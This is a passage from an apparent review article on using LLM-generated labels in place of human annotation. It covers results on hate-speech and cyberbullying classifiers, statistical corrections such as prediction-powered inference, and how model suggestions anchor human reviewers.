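Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured what happens when synthetic data replaces human data. They used four datasets for checking whether a text supports a claim and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated new claims with labels, or new questions with answers, from the source texts. The researchers kept the size of each training set fixed, raised its synthetic share step by step, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each version.

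On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human data with synthetic data reduced performance only slightly, while replacing the last 10% reduced it sharply. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones gave reliably better results than including none. The pattern also held with other models, including when GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the synthetic data.

One possible explanation is that human training and test examples share quirks unrelated to the task. The researchers checked this by training on some fact-checking datasets and testing on another. More synthetic data still made the results worse, so the human examples seem to have had value beyond any shared quirks.

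Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it would take to match the benefit of 200 extra human examples. The estimate was over 17,000 for one fact-checking dataset, or about 85 for each human example. For another, the median estimate was only 237. They warn against taking the largest estimates literally, since these come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data.

A hate-speech project may not be able to replace 90% of its human labels safely. Careful readers usually agree on whether a passage supports a claim, so a few human examples can show a classifier what that task requires. When people disagree about offensiveness, 125 labels can't cover many points of view, since a group that makes up 4% of the annotators would supply only about five labels. The study also replaced the text, not just the labels. The synthetic questions were longer than the human ones, and the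 synthetic text copied more from its sources, so unnatural writing may explain part of the drop in performance.

### Hate speech on TikTok

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test for a sensitive domain, using real comments and changing only the source of the labels. The researchers collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants. Crowdworkers and models both judged whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

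The researchers trained four small classifiers ten times on each set of labels. The table gives their average macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hostile and non-hostile comments, so the rarer hostile class counts as much as the common one.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
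| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels performed about as well as those trained on the same number of human labels. Three of the four classifiers did better with GPT-5.2's larger set of labels than with the human ones. The human labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool for $28. This is strong evidence that synthetic labels can train a useful hate-speech classifier.

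The human training labels could have been better, however. Only one crowdworker labelled each training comment, and some crowdworkers were much stricter than others. In the main round, the share of comments they called hostile ranged from 16% to 37%. Labels from three people per comment would probably have made a better training set, but would have cost about three times as much. The prompt also affected the results. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2's answers to a single question about hostility scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower than those trained on its answers to the two questions.

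### Could the TikTok test detect lost viewpoints?

Six crowdworkers labelled a separate set of 1,200 comments. Three or all six of them judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. The researchers used 85% of these comments for the final test and the rest to decide when to stop training. A domain expert relabelled 120 comments and agreed with the majority on 88% of them, so the labels were reasonably dependable.

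All six crowdworkers lived in Germany. Five were white and one was Asian, and two had a first language other than German. Hakimi and colleagues did not select them for their political views, or to represent the groups that the comments were about, such as Syrians, Ukrainians and Muslims. If most Syrians in Germany would find a comment hostile but these six people did not, a classifier that labelled it harmless would be scored as correct.

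The researchers also scored the classifiers against two kinds of "soft" labels, which keep some of the disagreement between annotators. The first is a probability calculated from the votes. If two of six people call a comment hostile, its score is (2 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 0.375. The second weights each annotator's votes by their estimated reliability. With both kinds, the same three classifiers did better when trained on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels.

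These scores can show whether a classifier ignores closely split votes, but not which groups the dissenters belonged to. The reliability estimate can even penalise an uncommon viewpoint, since someone who is alone in recognising an insult may look unreliable. The test could therefore show that synthetic labels preserved agreement with this small panel, but not that they preserved the views of the people targeted.

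Overall scores also hid some differences that the test could measure. GPT-5.2 flagged comments about border control 49 percentage points more often than people did. Only about 11 of the test comments were on this subject, so leaving them out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004.

Classifiers trained on synthetic labels also tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with a confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on the larger GPT-5.2 set and 21% to 39% for those trained on the larger Qwen3.5 set. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on synthetic labels.

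### Cyberbullying and rare classes

Synthetic labels also did fairly well in *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025), a study meant to help protect children with a small classifier that could run on their phones. The researchers used 2,192 expert-labelled WhatsApp messages from role-play exercises in which pre-teens acted out bullying. The classifier reached 81.5% accuracy when trained on the experts' labels, 79.1% when trained on labels from Llama 3.3 for the same messages, and 77.9% when trained on those from GPT-4o.

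Accuracy understates the differences because about 70% of the test messages were harmless. The gap between human and Llama labels was 2.4 points on accuracy but 3.5 points on macro-F1 (77.0 against 73.5). GPT-4o's labels scored 70.2 on macro-F1.

GPT-4o labelled the test messages more accurately than Llama (83.1% against 80.4%), but the classifier trained on its labels performed worse than the one trained on Llama's. A team choosing a labelling model therefore needs to test the classifier trained on each model's labels, as well as measure each model's agreement with people.

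Results fell further when the models wrote the messages as well as the labels. Training on Llama's artificial conversations gave an accuracy of 75.8% at best. Training on GPT-4o's gave about 70%, hardly better than labelling everything harmless, and a macro-F1 of only about 45.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found larger losses, especially for rare classes. They compared classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on labels from two small Qwen 2.5 models. For film reviews, where positive and negative were equally common, the source of the labels hardly mattered. For tweets labelled to separate hate speech from merely offensive language, switching from human labels to the larger Qwen model's labels reduced accuracy from 91.1% to 83.9% and macro-F1 from 75.2 to 56.5. Both the labelling models and the classifiers did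 poorly on the rarer classes.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 10,000 posts are hate speech, and the labelling model finds 30 of them and makes no other mistakes. Its labels are 99.3% accurate, but 70 of the 100 hate speech posts in the classifier's training data are labelled harmless. If the classifier learns to reproduce these labels exactly, its F1 score for hate speech is only 0.46.

Labelling more posts in the same way wouldn't solve the problem. Lu and Smith divide a classifier's expected error into two parts:

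error ≈ difference between the true labels and the labelling model + difference between the labelling model and the classifier

Adding more synthetic labels can help a classifier copy the labelling model more closely, but it can't correct the labelling model's own errors. In the TikTok study, adding more GPT-5.2 labels improved three of the four classifiers but made german-bert worse.

Lu and Smith also found that their classifiers became less stable. They trained each one five times. On political manifestos, 82% of the predictions were the same in all five runs when the labels came from people, but only 30% were when the labels came from the larger Qwen model. A text's label could therefore depend on which run the team used.

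Lu and Smith tried two ways to repair the labels. In the first, they replaced the labels the model was least certain about with human ones. On the tweets, this raised macro-F1 only from 56.5 to 61.4, presumably because the model was confident about many of its mistakes. In the second, they prompted the model several times per item, with different examples in the prompt, and used a human label whenever the answers differed. Macro-F1 rose to 74.1, close to the 75.2 with human labels throughout, but this method takes several model calls per item, and predictions on the tweets remained less stable.

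The largest Qwen model in this study had only 7 billion parameters. The TikTok study used better labelling models, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Its hostile class was also less rare, at about 22% of the test comments. Lu and Smith's warning applies most to projects that use a small model to find something uncommon, such as threats of violence.

### Why the test set needs human labels

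A synthetic training label can be useful even if it is wrong, because the aim of training is a good classifier, and testing can show whether it produced one. Errors in the test labels have no similar check. If a model wrote those labels, a classifier that copies the model's errors is scored as correct, which is the circularity Soboroff warned about.

Kazemi and colleagues' classifiers often scored above 90% on artificial validation messages, compared with less than 83% on real messages, probably because the artificial messages were less varied. Synthetic test data can be misleading, so both the text and the labels of a test set should come from people.

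Human labels can't make up for a test set that leaves out the hard cases. In the TikTok study, a Llama model first discarded more than 90% of the comments as unrelated to immigration. GPT-5.2 checked 500 of the discarded comments and found none relevant, but no person checked them. If both models missed the same coded references to immigrants, the comments containing them never reached the human annotators. Hakimi and colleagues say that human checks of discarded comments would strengthen their validation. Checking a random sample would be enough to start with.

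As with the agreement tests, one overall score isn't enough in a sensitive domain. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored an overall F1 of 85.5% on a set of machine-written hate speech. It scored 92.8% on comments about Christians but only 63.5% on comments about straight people. Separate scores like these can show which targets a classifier protects poorly. To find out which raters' views the classifier no longer reflects, the team also needs each rater's answer and group, as in DICES.

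Teams also need human labels before the final test, to choose the weight, the cap or the point at which training stops. Making these choices on synthetic labels tends to favour the classifier that best matches the labelling model, and making them on the final test set inflates the test score. It is safest to keep separate sets of human labels for these choices and for the final test. A project that can afford only 1,000 human labels may therefore do better to use most of them for choosing and testing, and to rely more on synthetic labels for training.

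## Statistical methods that limit the weight of synthetic labels

Many projects label data to estimate a number, such as the share of hostile posts on a forum, rather than to train a classifier. A model's mistakes can distort that estimate even when most of its labels are right. Statistical methods can use a small set of human labels to measure and remove the distortion, and to set how much weight the model's labels get.

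### Wrong conclusions from model labels

To see how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions, researchers used 18 language models, from 1-billion-parameter models up to GPT-4o, to repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social-science studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same analysis with human labels and with a model's labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

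The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. When human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of cases. When human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

Random mistakes would mostly hide real differences between groups. Purely random labels created a false difference only 8% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-4o's labels, which suggests that GPT-4o makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. Suppose 20% of posts are hostile in each of two forums, and a model catches 90% of them in the first forum but 60% in the second. Its labels would show a false difference, with 18% of posts hostile in the first forum and 12% in the second.

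High accuracy gave little protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk was also unrelated to agreement among human annotators, and labels from models that passed the alternative annotator test could still lead to wrong conclusions.

The 31% needs careful interpretation. It treats a result just under the significance threshold and one just over it as opposite conclusions, although the estimates may be nearly the same. Two careful human samples would sometimes disagree in this way too. The researchers also removed every item on which annotators disagreed, so the figure is weak evidence about contested judgements. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

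By choosing among models and prompts, a researcher could get a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and for 70% using only the seven best models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to their analysis in advance and run it on the next eligible model to be released, which they can't have tried beforehand. In a test, six of the seven configurations that had produced false results with the earlier model did not do so with the new one. Preregistration makes it harder to pick a model for the results it gives, but it can't correct a mistake that the old and new models share.

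Human labels did most to reduce accidental errors, but how the researchers used them mattered:

- Choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.
- Adding human labels to the model's labels without any correction still gave false differences in 30% to 38% of cases.
- The best statistical correction brought false differences down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, corrected analyses missed many more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points.
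- Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

The last result is surprising because the corrections use the model's labels in addition to the same human labels, so in theory they should do at least as well as human labels alone. How the corrections work helps explain why they may not.

### Correcting an average

The best-known correction is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight that controls how much the model's labels count. To estimate an average rating, the method needs three things: human ratings (Y) of a random sample of n items, the model's ratings (f) of the same items, and the model's ratings of a much larger set of N items. The estimate is:

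estimate = mean(Y) + λ × [mean of f over the large set − mean of f over the human sample]

Suppose a model rates the offensiveness of 10,000 forum comments from 1 to 5, and its average rating is 2.7. People rate another 200 comments picked at random from the same forum, and the average of their ratings is 2.0. The model's average for those 200 is 2.6. If the weight λ is 1, the estimate is 2.0 + (2.7 − 2.6) = 2.1.

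There are two ways to understand this result. The model rated the 200 comments 0.6 points higher than people did, so its average of 2.7 for the large set is probably about 0.6 too high as well. Alternatively, the model rated the 200 comments as slightly milder than the forum as a whole, so the human average of 2.0 is probably a little too low.

If λ is 0, the method does not use the model's labels and returns the average of the human labels. For any λ, the estimate is right on average, however bad the model is, because the term in brackets averages zero over repeated random samples. The choice of λ affects only how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next.

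This guarantee depends on random sampling. If people rate only the comments that users reported, the model's error on those comments may differ from its error on the rest, and the correction would then be wrong for the forum as a whole. Researchers can sample some comments more often than others, as long as they know each comment's chance of selection and every chance is above zero.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same formulas to combine a small survey with information about a whole population. The weighted version matches an estimator from the 1970s.

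### How the data determine the weight

The best λ is the one that gives the estimate the smallest variance. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the variance as:

variance = Var(Y)/n + λ² × Var(f) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × Cov(Y, f)/n

The first term is the uncertainty from using human labels alone. The second is the extra noise that the model's labels bring in, and it grows with the square of their weight. The third is the noise that cancels out when human and model ratings rise and fall together, which the covariance, Cov(Y, f), measures. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

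λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

The weight λ rises when the model's ratings follow people's ratings more closely, and falls when they vary more for other reasons. The term n/N accounts for the uncertainty in the model's average over the large set, which hardly matters when N is large. λ changes only the precision of an estimate, unlike the weight on synthetic labels in training.

Now suppose that researchers want the average rating for each of two groups. They collect 200 human ratings from each group (n = 200) and have the same model rate 10,000 comments (N = 10,000). People's and the model's ratings have the same spread, so λ is just the correlation between them divided by 1.02. The number of human labels that would give the same precision without a model is:

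equivalent human labels = n / [1 − correlation² × N/(n + N)]

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the group's ratings and the model's | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best λ | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| What 200 human labels are worth with the best λ | 537 | 208 |
| What they are worth if λ is 1 | 476 | 123 |
| What they are worth if both groups share a λ of 0.49 | 434 | 191 |

The model's labels are as useful as more than 300 extra human labels for group A, but as useful as eight for group B. If the researchers trusted the model fully in group B, they would lose the equivalent of 77 human labels. A compromise weight for both groups would still help group A a great deal, but it would also leave group B worse off than if the researchers had never used the model.

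A team can therefore calculate the weight λ from each group's human ratings instead of deciding in advance how far to trust a model. The weight will be low where the model predicts that group's ratings poorly. This is a much better basis than the model's reputation or its average agreement with all raters.

The example also shows that uncorrected labels can mislead, because they give the narrowest interval but centre it about 0.6 points too high. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the usual 95% margin of error for 10,000 model labels is ±0.02, so the uncorrected interval would run from 2.68 to 2.72. For 200 human labels, the margin is ±0.14. The correction reduces this to about ±0.08 in group A but leaves it at ±0.14 in group B.

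When researchers compare the two groups, most of the uncertainty comes from the less certain average. The margin of error for the difference is about ±0.16. Another 100 human ratings would reduce it to ±0.15 if they came from group A and ±0.14 if they came from group B, so researchers should collect additional human ratings where the model is least useful, in this case group B.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to savings

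Chen and colleagues give a rule of thumb for planning a study. When the model has labelled a very large set, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the model's labels and human ratings. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the number by about 64%, 0.5 by 25%, and 0.2 by 4%.

Model errors reduce λ when they vary from comment to comment, but not when they are constant. If a model rates every comment exactly one point too high, its ratings still correlate perfectly with people's ratings, and the correction removes the extra point. Stricter labelling, like that of the nine models in the Rasch analysis, therefore matters less here than in moderation.

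For rare labels, a model can be very accurate and still save little human labeling. The model in the earlier example, which found only 30 of the 100 hate speech posts among 10,000 posts, was 99.3% accurate, but the squared correlation between its labels and the true ones was only about 0.30. Someone using it to estimate the share of hate speech would still need about 70% as many human labels as they would without it.

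Researchers can get more information from the same model by keeping its full probabilities instead of only the most likely label. A yes-or-no label is the same whether the model gives a comment a 51% or a 99% chance of being offensive. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the probabilities can make corrected estimates more efficient. This takes little extra work if the model's provider makes the probabilities available.

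### Perspective-Driven Inference

Most corrections assume that each item has one true label. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) introduces Perspective-Driven Inference (PDI), which instead estimates a separate average for each group of raters. PDI also directs more of the human labelling to groups whose ratings the model predicts poorly.

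PDI first collects a random sample of human ratings. A second, much simpler model then learns to predict the language model's squared error from each rater's demographics. In each later batch, the researchers are more likely to select raters from groups with larger predicted errors, and they update the error predictions as new ratings arrive. They weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection so that heavily sampled groups don't distort the result.

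Mehrotra and colleagues tested PDI on 1,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. In each of 20 trials, the methods that used human labels could see about 200 of the ratings. The researchers then compared each method's estimates for three age groups with the averages from all the ratings. They also measured coverage, which is how often a method's confidence intervals contain the true value, or here the average from the full data. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

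| Method | Average coverage | Average error (percentage points) | Error for raters aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, task description | 11.7% | 20.11 | 27.90 |
| Model only, with a few labelled examples | 53.3% | 14.21 | 24.54 |
| Model only, persona prompt | 13.3% | 19.68 | 28.40 |
| PPI with random sampling | 95.0% | 3.86 | 5.64 |
| PDI | 95.0% | 6.04 | 5.24 |

The model-only intervals usually missed the correct value, and for raters aged 35 to 49, the persona prompt's intervals missed it in all 20 trials. Both corrected methods reached 95% coverage with the same model.

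The case for PDI over plain PPI is much weaker. PDI's error for the oldest group was 0.4 points lower, which could easily be chance in 20 trials. Its error for raters aged 18 to 34 was three times as high (7.31 points against 2.38). On a second task, rating the politeness of emails, PDI reduced the error for the oldest group from 13.63 to 11.23 points and raised coverage from 85% to 95%, but its average error was again higher. Mehrotra and colleagues present PDI as a way to improve estimates for the groups that models represent worst, not as a better method overall.

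Correction also mattered less for politeness, where the model-only methods already had average coverage of 88% to 93%, though the version with a few labelled examples reached only 75% for the oldest raters. A team can't tell in advance how much correction will matter, which is a good reason to collect the human sample anyway.

PDI doesn't automatically help every small group. For offensiveness, it raised the average number of ratings from people aged 50 and over from 21.6 to 25.8, but lowered the number from Black raters from 9.0 to 6.8. The evaluation was by age group, so the effect on the estimate for Black raters is unknown, but an average of 6.8 ratings is too few for a precise estimate. A team that cares about a particular group should set a minimum number of ratings for it.

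The method also can't separate a model's error about a group from disagreement within the group. When members disagree widely, even a model that predicts their exact average has a large error for many of them, so a large error doesn't prove that the model is wrong about the group. Collecting more ratings from a divided group is still useful, because estimating its average precisely takes a larger sample.

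Selecting more raters from poorly modelled groups gives those groups more influence over the result, but also more of the work. Mehrotra and colleagues note that these groups are often already marginalised, and recommend telling participants about this and paying them accordingly.

### Sending uncertain items to people

Another way to make good use of the human annotation budget is to choose which texts people label, instead of choosing the raters. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) prompt an LLM for a label for each text and the probability that the label is right. As human labels come in, they train a simple model to predict the LLM's errors from these probabilities. Texts with a large predicted error are then more likely to go to human raters.

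The method, Confidence-Driven Inference, estimates an average by calculating a value for every text and averaging the values. A text that people didn't label contributes λ × f. A text that they did label contributes:

λ × f + (Y − λ × f) / chance of selection

If a text had a 5% chance of selection, the formula multiplies the difference between its human label and weighted model label by 20, because it represents about 20 texts with the same chance, most of which have no human label. Without this step, the model would look worse than it is because the human sample consists largely of hard texts.

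Gligorić and colleagues tested their method on how hedging affects the perceived politeness of a request, stances on global warming, and political bias in the media. In each setting, the method needed over 25% fewer human labels and kept the target coverage. Treating the model's labels as human ones could give very inaccurate estimates with poor coverage.

Replacing only the model's least confident labels with human ones, as in the experiments with small Qwen models, leaves the confident mistakes in place. Confidence-Driven Inference gives even the most confident labels some chance of a human check, so confident mistakes don't bias the estimate, though they can make it vary widely.

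Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments contain a coded slur, the model labels all of them harmless with high confidence, and each has a 1% chance of being selected for human labeling. On average, people will label one of these comments, and each one they label will count for 100. But about 37% of the time they will see none, and the estimate will miss the slur. Nothing in the sample will then reveal the problem, and the confidence interval will be too narrow. A higher minimum chance of selection reduces this risk but leaves fewer human labels for texts where the model's confidence is low.

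### When the raters are not representative

Randomly sampling comments doesn't correct for unrepresentative raters. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, and some may stop when the material becomes upsetting. Ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI) will then produce a precise estimate of what the remaining raters think, which may differ from what the general population thinks.

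Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a method for this problem that uses two statistical models. The first predicts a person's rating from the content, the person's traits and a persona-prompted rating from a language model. The second gives more weight to ratings from people who are underrepresented. The estimate is:

estimate = average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (actual rating − predicted rating) among the recruited raters

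For example, if half of a health chatbot's users are over 50 but only a tenth of the recruited raters are, each older rater's correction gets a weight of 5. If half of the older raters then drop out, corrections from those who remain get a weight of 10. Younger people make up half of the users and 90% of the recruits, so their corrections get a weight of about 0.56 if none of them drop out.

"Doubly robust" means that one of the two models can be poor if the other is good enough. If the predictions are accurate, there is little to correct, so errors in the weights hardly matter. If the weights are accurate, the second term removes the errors in the predictions. Persona-prompted ratings are only an input to the prediction model, so the method can tolerate bad ones. This is a much safer use of personas than presenting their answers as a group's views.

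Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on conversations and human ratings from DICES, the chatbot-safety dataset, after making the sample of raters and conversations unrepresentative in various ways. They were aiming for 95% coverage:

| Method | Average coverage on DICES |
|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0% |
| PPI with the weight λ | 1% |
| A more flexible version of PPI (RePPI) | 40% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 32% |
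| Doubly robust, improved weights | 86% |

The weights are less erratic in the improved method because it estimates them in one step instead of dividing the outputs of two separate models. Its coverage still fell short of 95%. The test was also partly artificial, because the researchers simulated the dropouts and made most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to human ratings. With real persona ratings, the method still had clearly better coverage than RePPI, although GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.43.

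PPI's drop to 1% is at least as important, because it shows that a correction that works almost perfectly with a random sample can fail almost completely without one. The resulting interval looks no less precise. On DICES, PPI's intervals were about a third as wide as those of the improved doubly robust method.

Reweighting works only if people with the same recorded traits would rate the same content alike, whether or not they were in the sample. This is doubtful for offensive material, because ratings also depend on attitudes, which few datasets record. If the Black raters who quit are the ones the posts upset most, giving more weight to the Black raters who stayed won't recover the missing views. Reweighting also can't recover the views of a group if none of its members took part.

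### Small and intersecting groups

The theory says that a well-chosen λ can't make an estimate worse than human labels alone. That is true only when there are many human labels, because researchers have to estimate λ from the same small sample that they want to improve. Mani and colleagues work out the price of this. When ratings follow a bell curve and the model has labelled a very large set, the weighted method helps only if:

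correlation > 1/√(n − 2)

With 200 human labels, the correlation has to exceed 0.07, which it would for most models. The threshold rises to 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.38 with nine. So in group B, where the correlation is 0.2, the model would help with 200 labels but do harm with 20.

Using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the human labels in half, choosing λ on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. But each λ then depends on half as many labels, which raises the required correlation further, to 0.35 with 20 labels.

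This probably partly explains why human labels alone often beat the corrections in the replication of the 37 tasks. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes that the benefit of the weighted method is often small or negligible in practice. It adds that a model's quality is rarely uniform, so including its predictions everywhere can worsen an estimate even if some of them are very good. It proposes using the predictions selectively.

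Ratings are even scarcer for intersecting groups. Mehrotra and colleagues analysed gender, age and education separately because combining them would have left too few ratings in each combination. If 9 of 200 ratings come from Black raters, and about one rater in ten is over 50, we would expect about one rating from a Black rater over 50. No choice of λ can produce a reliable estimate of that group's views from a single rating. Collecting 200 ratings from each of the 30 groups in the DIVE image-safety dataset would take 6,000 ratings.

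When a group has too few human ratings, a team can recruit more raters from that group, report a wide interval based on the human ratings alone, or say that it has no usable estimate. Borrowing λ from a larger group keeps the estimate unbiased as long as the human ratings in the formula still come from the small group. However, it can make the estimate less precise, as the shared weight did in group B.

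### No help with individual decisions

These methods correct averages and other summaries of a dataset but don't change individual labels. Suppose a model flags 3,000 of 10,000 comments as offensive, and the corrected estimate is that people would flag 2,200. A researcher can report that estimate with a margin of error. If the estimate is right, at least 800 of the model's flags are wrong, but the estimate doesn't show which ones, so a moderator who removes all 3,000 comments will also remove the ones flagged wrongly.

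The same applies to a rule such as hiding any comment that at least half of the targeted group finds offensive. Human ratings from a sample can show that the model overestimates the group's reaction by 10 percentage points on average, and the platform can lower all the estimates accordingly. But the model may have underestimated the reaction to a particular comment, and lowering that estimate would make the error worse. Someone has to look at the comment itself to catch such an error.

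## Studies of people who review or secretly use model labels

People who check a model's labels for errors often see the model's label beside each comment. The dataset's makers can then call the result "human-reviewed", but the reviewer might have chosen a different label without the suggestion. This influence of a suggestion on a person's judgement is called anchoring. To measure it, researchers compare labels from annotators who see a model's suggestions with labels from annotators who work on the same items without them, ideally assigning people to the two groups at random.

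Anchoring can change decisions even when it doesn't change the majority label. In the invented example of the comment about an ethnic group, four of ten raters found it offensive, including three of the four who belonged to the group. Suppose raters are shown the suggested label "not offensive" and half of those who disagree accept it. On average, the share who say "offensive" falls from 40% to 20% overall and from 75% to 37.5% within the targeted group. A platform that hides comments when at least half of the targeted group finds them offensive would now leave this one up. The raters would also look more reliable, because the chance that three picked at random all agree rises from 20% with four dissenters to 47% with two.

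### Conversations about vaccination

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring with 410 crowdworkers. Their main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text marked "from AI", or as options already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one.

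| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did little to limit their reliance on them, since most still adopted at least 81% of the suggestions. Annotators most often agreed unanimously with GPT-4 when its labels were already highlighted on the form.

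The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain some of the delay. These annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple test questions about as often as the others.

Both F1 calculations used the same GPT-4 labels, and only the answer key changed. A developer who tested GPT-4 against the "human-reviewed" labels would therefore have greatly overestimated how well it matched people working alone. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the answer key came from people who had seen its suggestions.

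Conclusions about the conversations changed too. Without suggestions, the majority found "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, the majority found it in 19, and it tied for second most common.

Some of these shifts may have been improvements. People who have to consider 20 labels can overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may remind them of it. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, a model caught several such omissions, including one for an Italian sentence complaining that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to compare against, so they couldn't tell useful reminders from deference to the model. But even if every change was an improvement, the assisted labels were no longer an independent test of GPT-4.

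The experiment used crowdworkers and a 2023 version of GPT-4. Experts, or people who belong to the communities in the recordings, might reject more suggestions. A newer model might make better suggestions, but agreement with it would still be poor evidence of what people would have said on their own.

### Later studies of agreement

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when people labeled social media comments about housing. The same annotators first labeled comments without a model, then corrected a model's labels. In the second round they agreed with one another much more, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's labels showed no similar shift between rounds, which makes it less likely that different comments caused the change. Practice could still explain part of it, because everyone did the unassisted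 round first.

A pilot study of video labelling had more favourable results. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 people mark where events began and ended and label them, for instance as "normal" or "abnormal". Across 180 sessions, AI suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent with one another. Their labels matched a human consensus about equally well with and without the suggestions. The researchers conclude that the suggestions mainly standardised where people placed the boundaries between events.

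This suggests that the harm from anchoring depends on what people are agreeing about. Little is lost if two annotators stop disagreeing over whether an event starts half a second earlier, but much more may be lost if they stop disagreeing about hate speech. Comparing labels with the consensus is a weak test of whether minority views are missing.

### Planted errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether reviewers notice wrong suggestions, using a task with known answers. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports. The screen presented each figure as an AI's answer, but the researchers had prepared the figures and planted errors in some of them. After three opening tables, each person reviewed seven more, four of which had a wrong figure.

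Reviewers judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have got 57%. The reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. Mistakes in hate speech labels often resemble these, since a reviewer has to decide, for example, whether a remark about border policy meets the definition of an attack on immigrants.

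Some reviewers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work made them accept more wrong figures but also reject fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no clear difference. Neither did showing reviewers three wrong figures at the start, which might have made them more careful.

Attitudes towards AI mattered more, as reviewers who viewed AI and automation favourably missed more errors than sceptics did, although the researchers measured attitudes for fewer than half of the participants. Black reviewers also accepted more wrong figures than Asian American reviewers, and people under 35 accepted more than older people. If similar differences occur in hate speech annotation, anchoring could suppress some groups' views more than others', even on a carefully balanced panel.

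Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them. But *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites an experiment in which a model's incorrect labels lowered human accuracy.

### What assistance can improve

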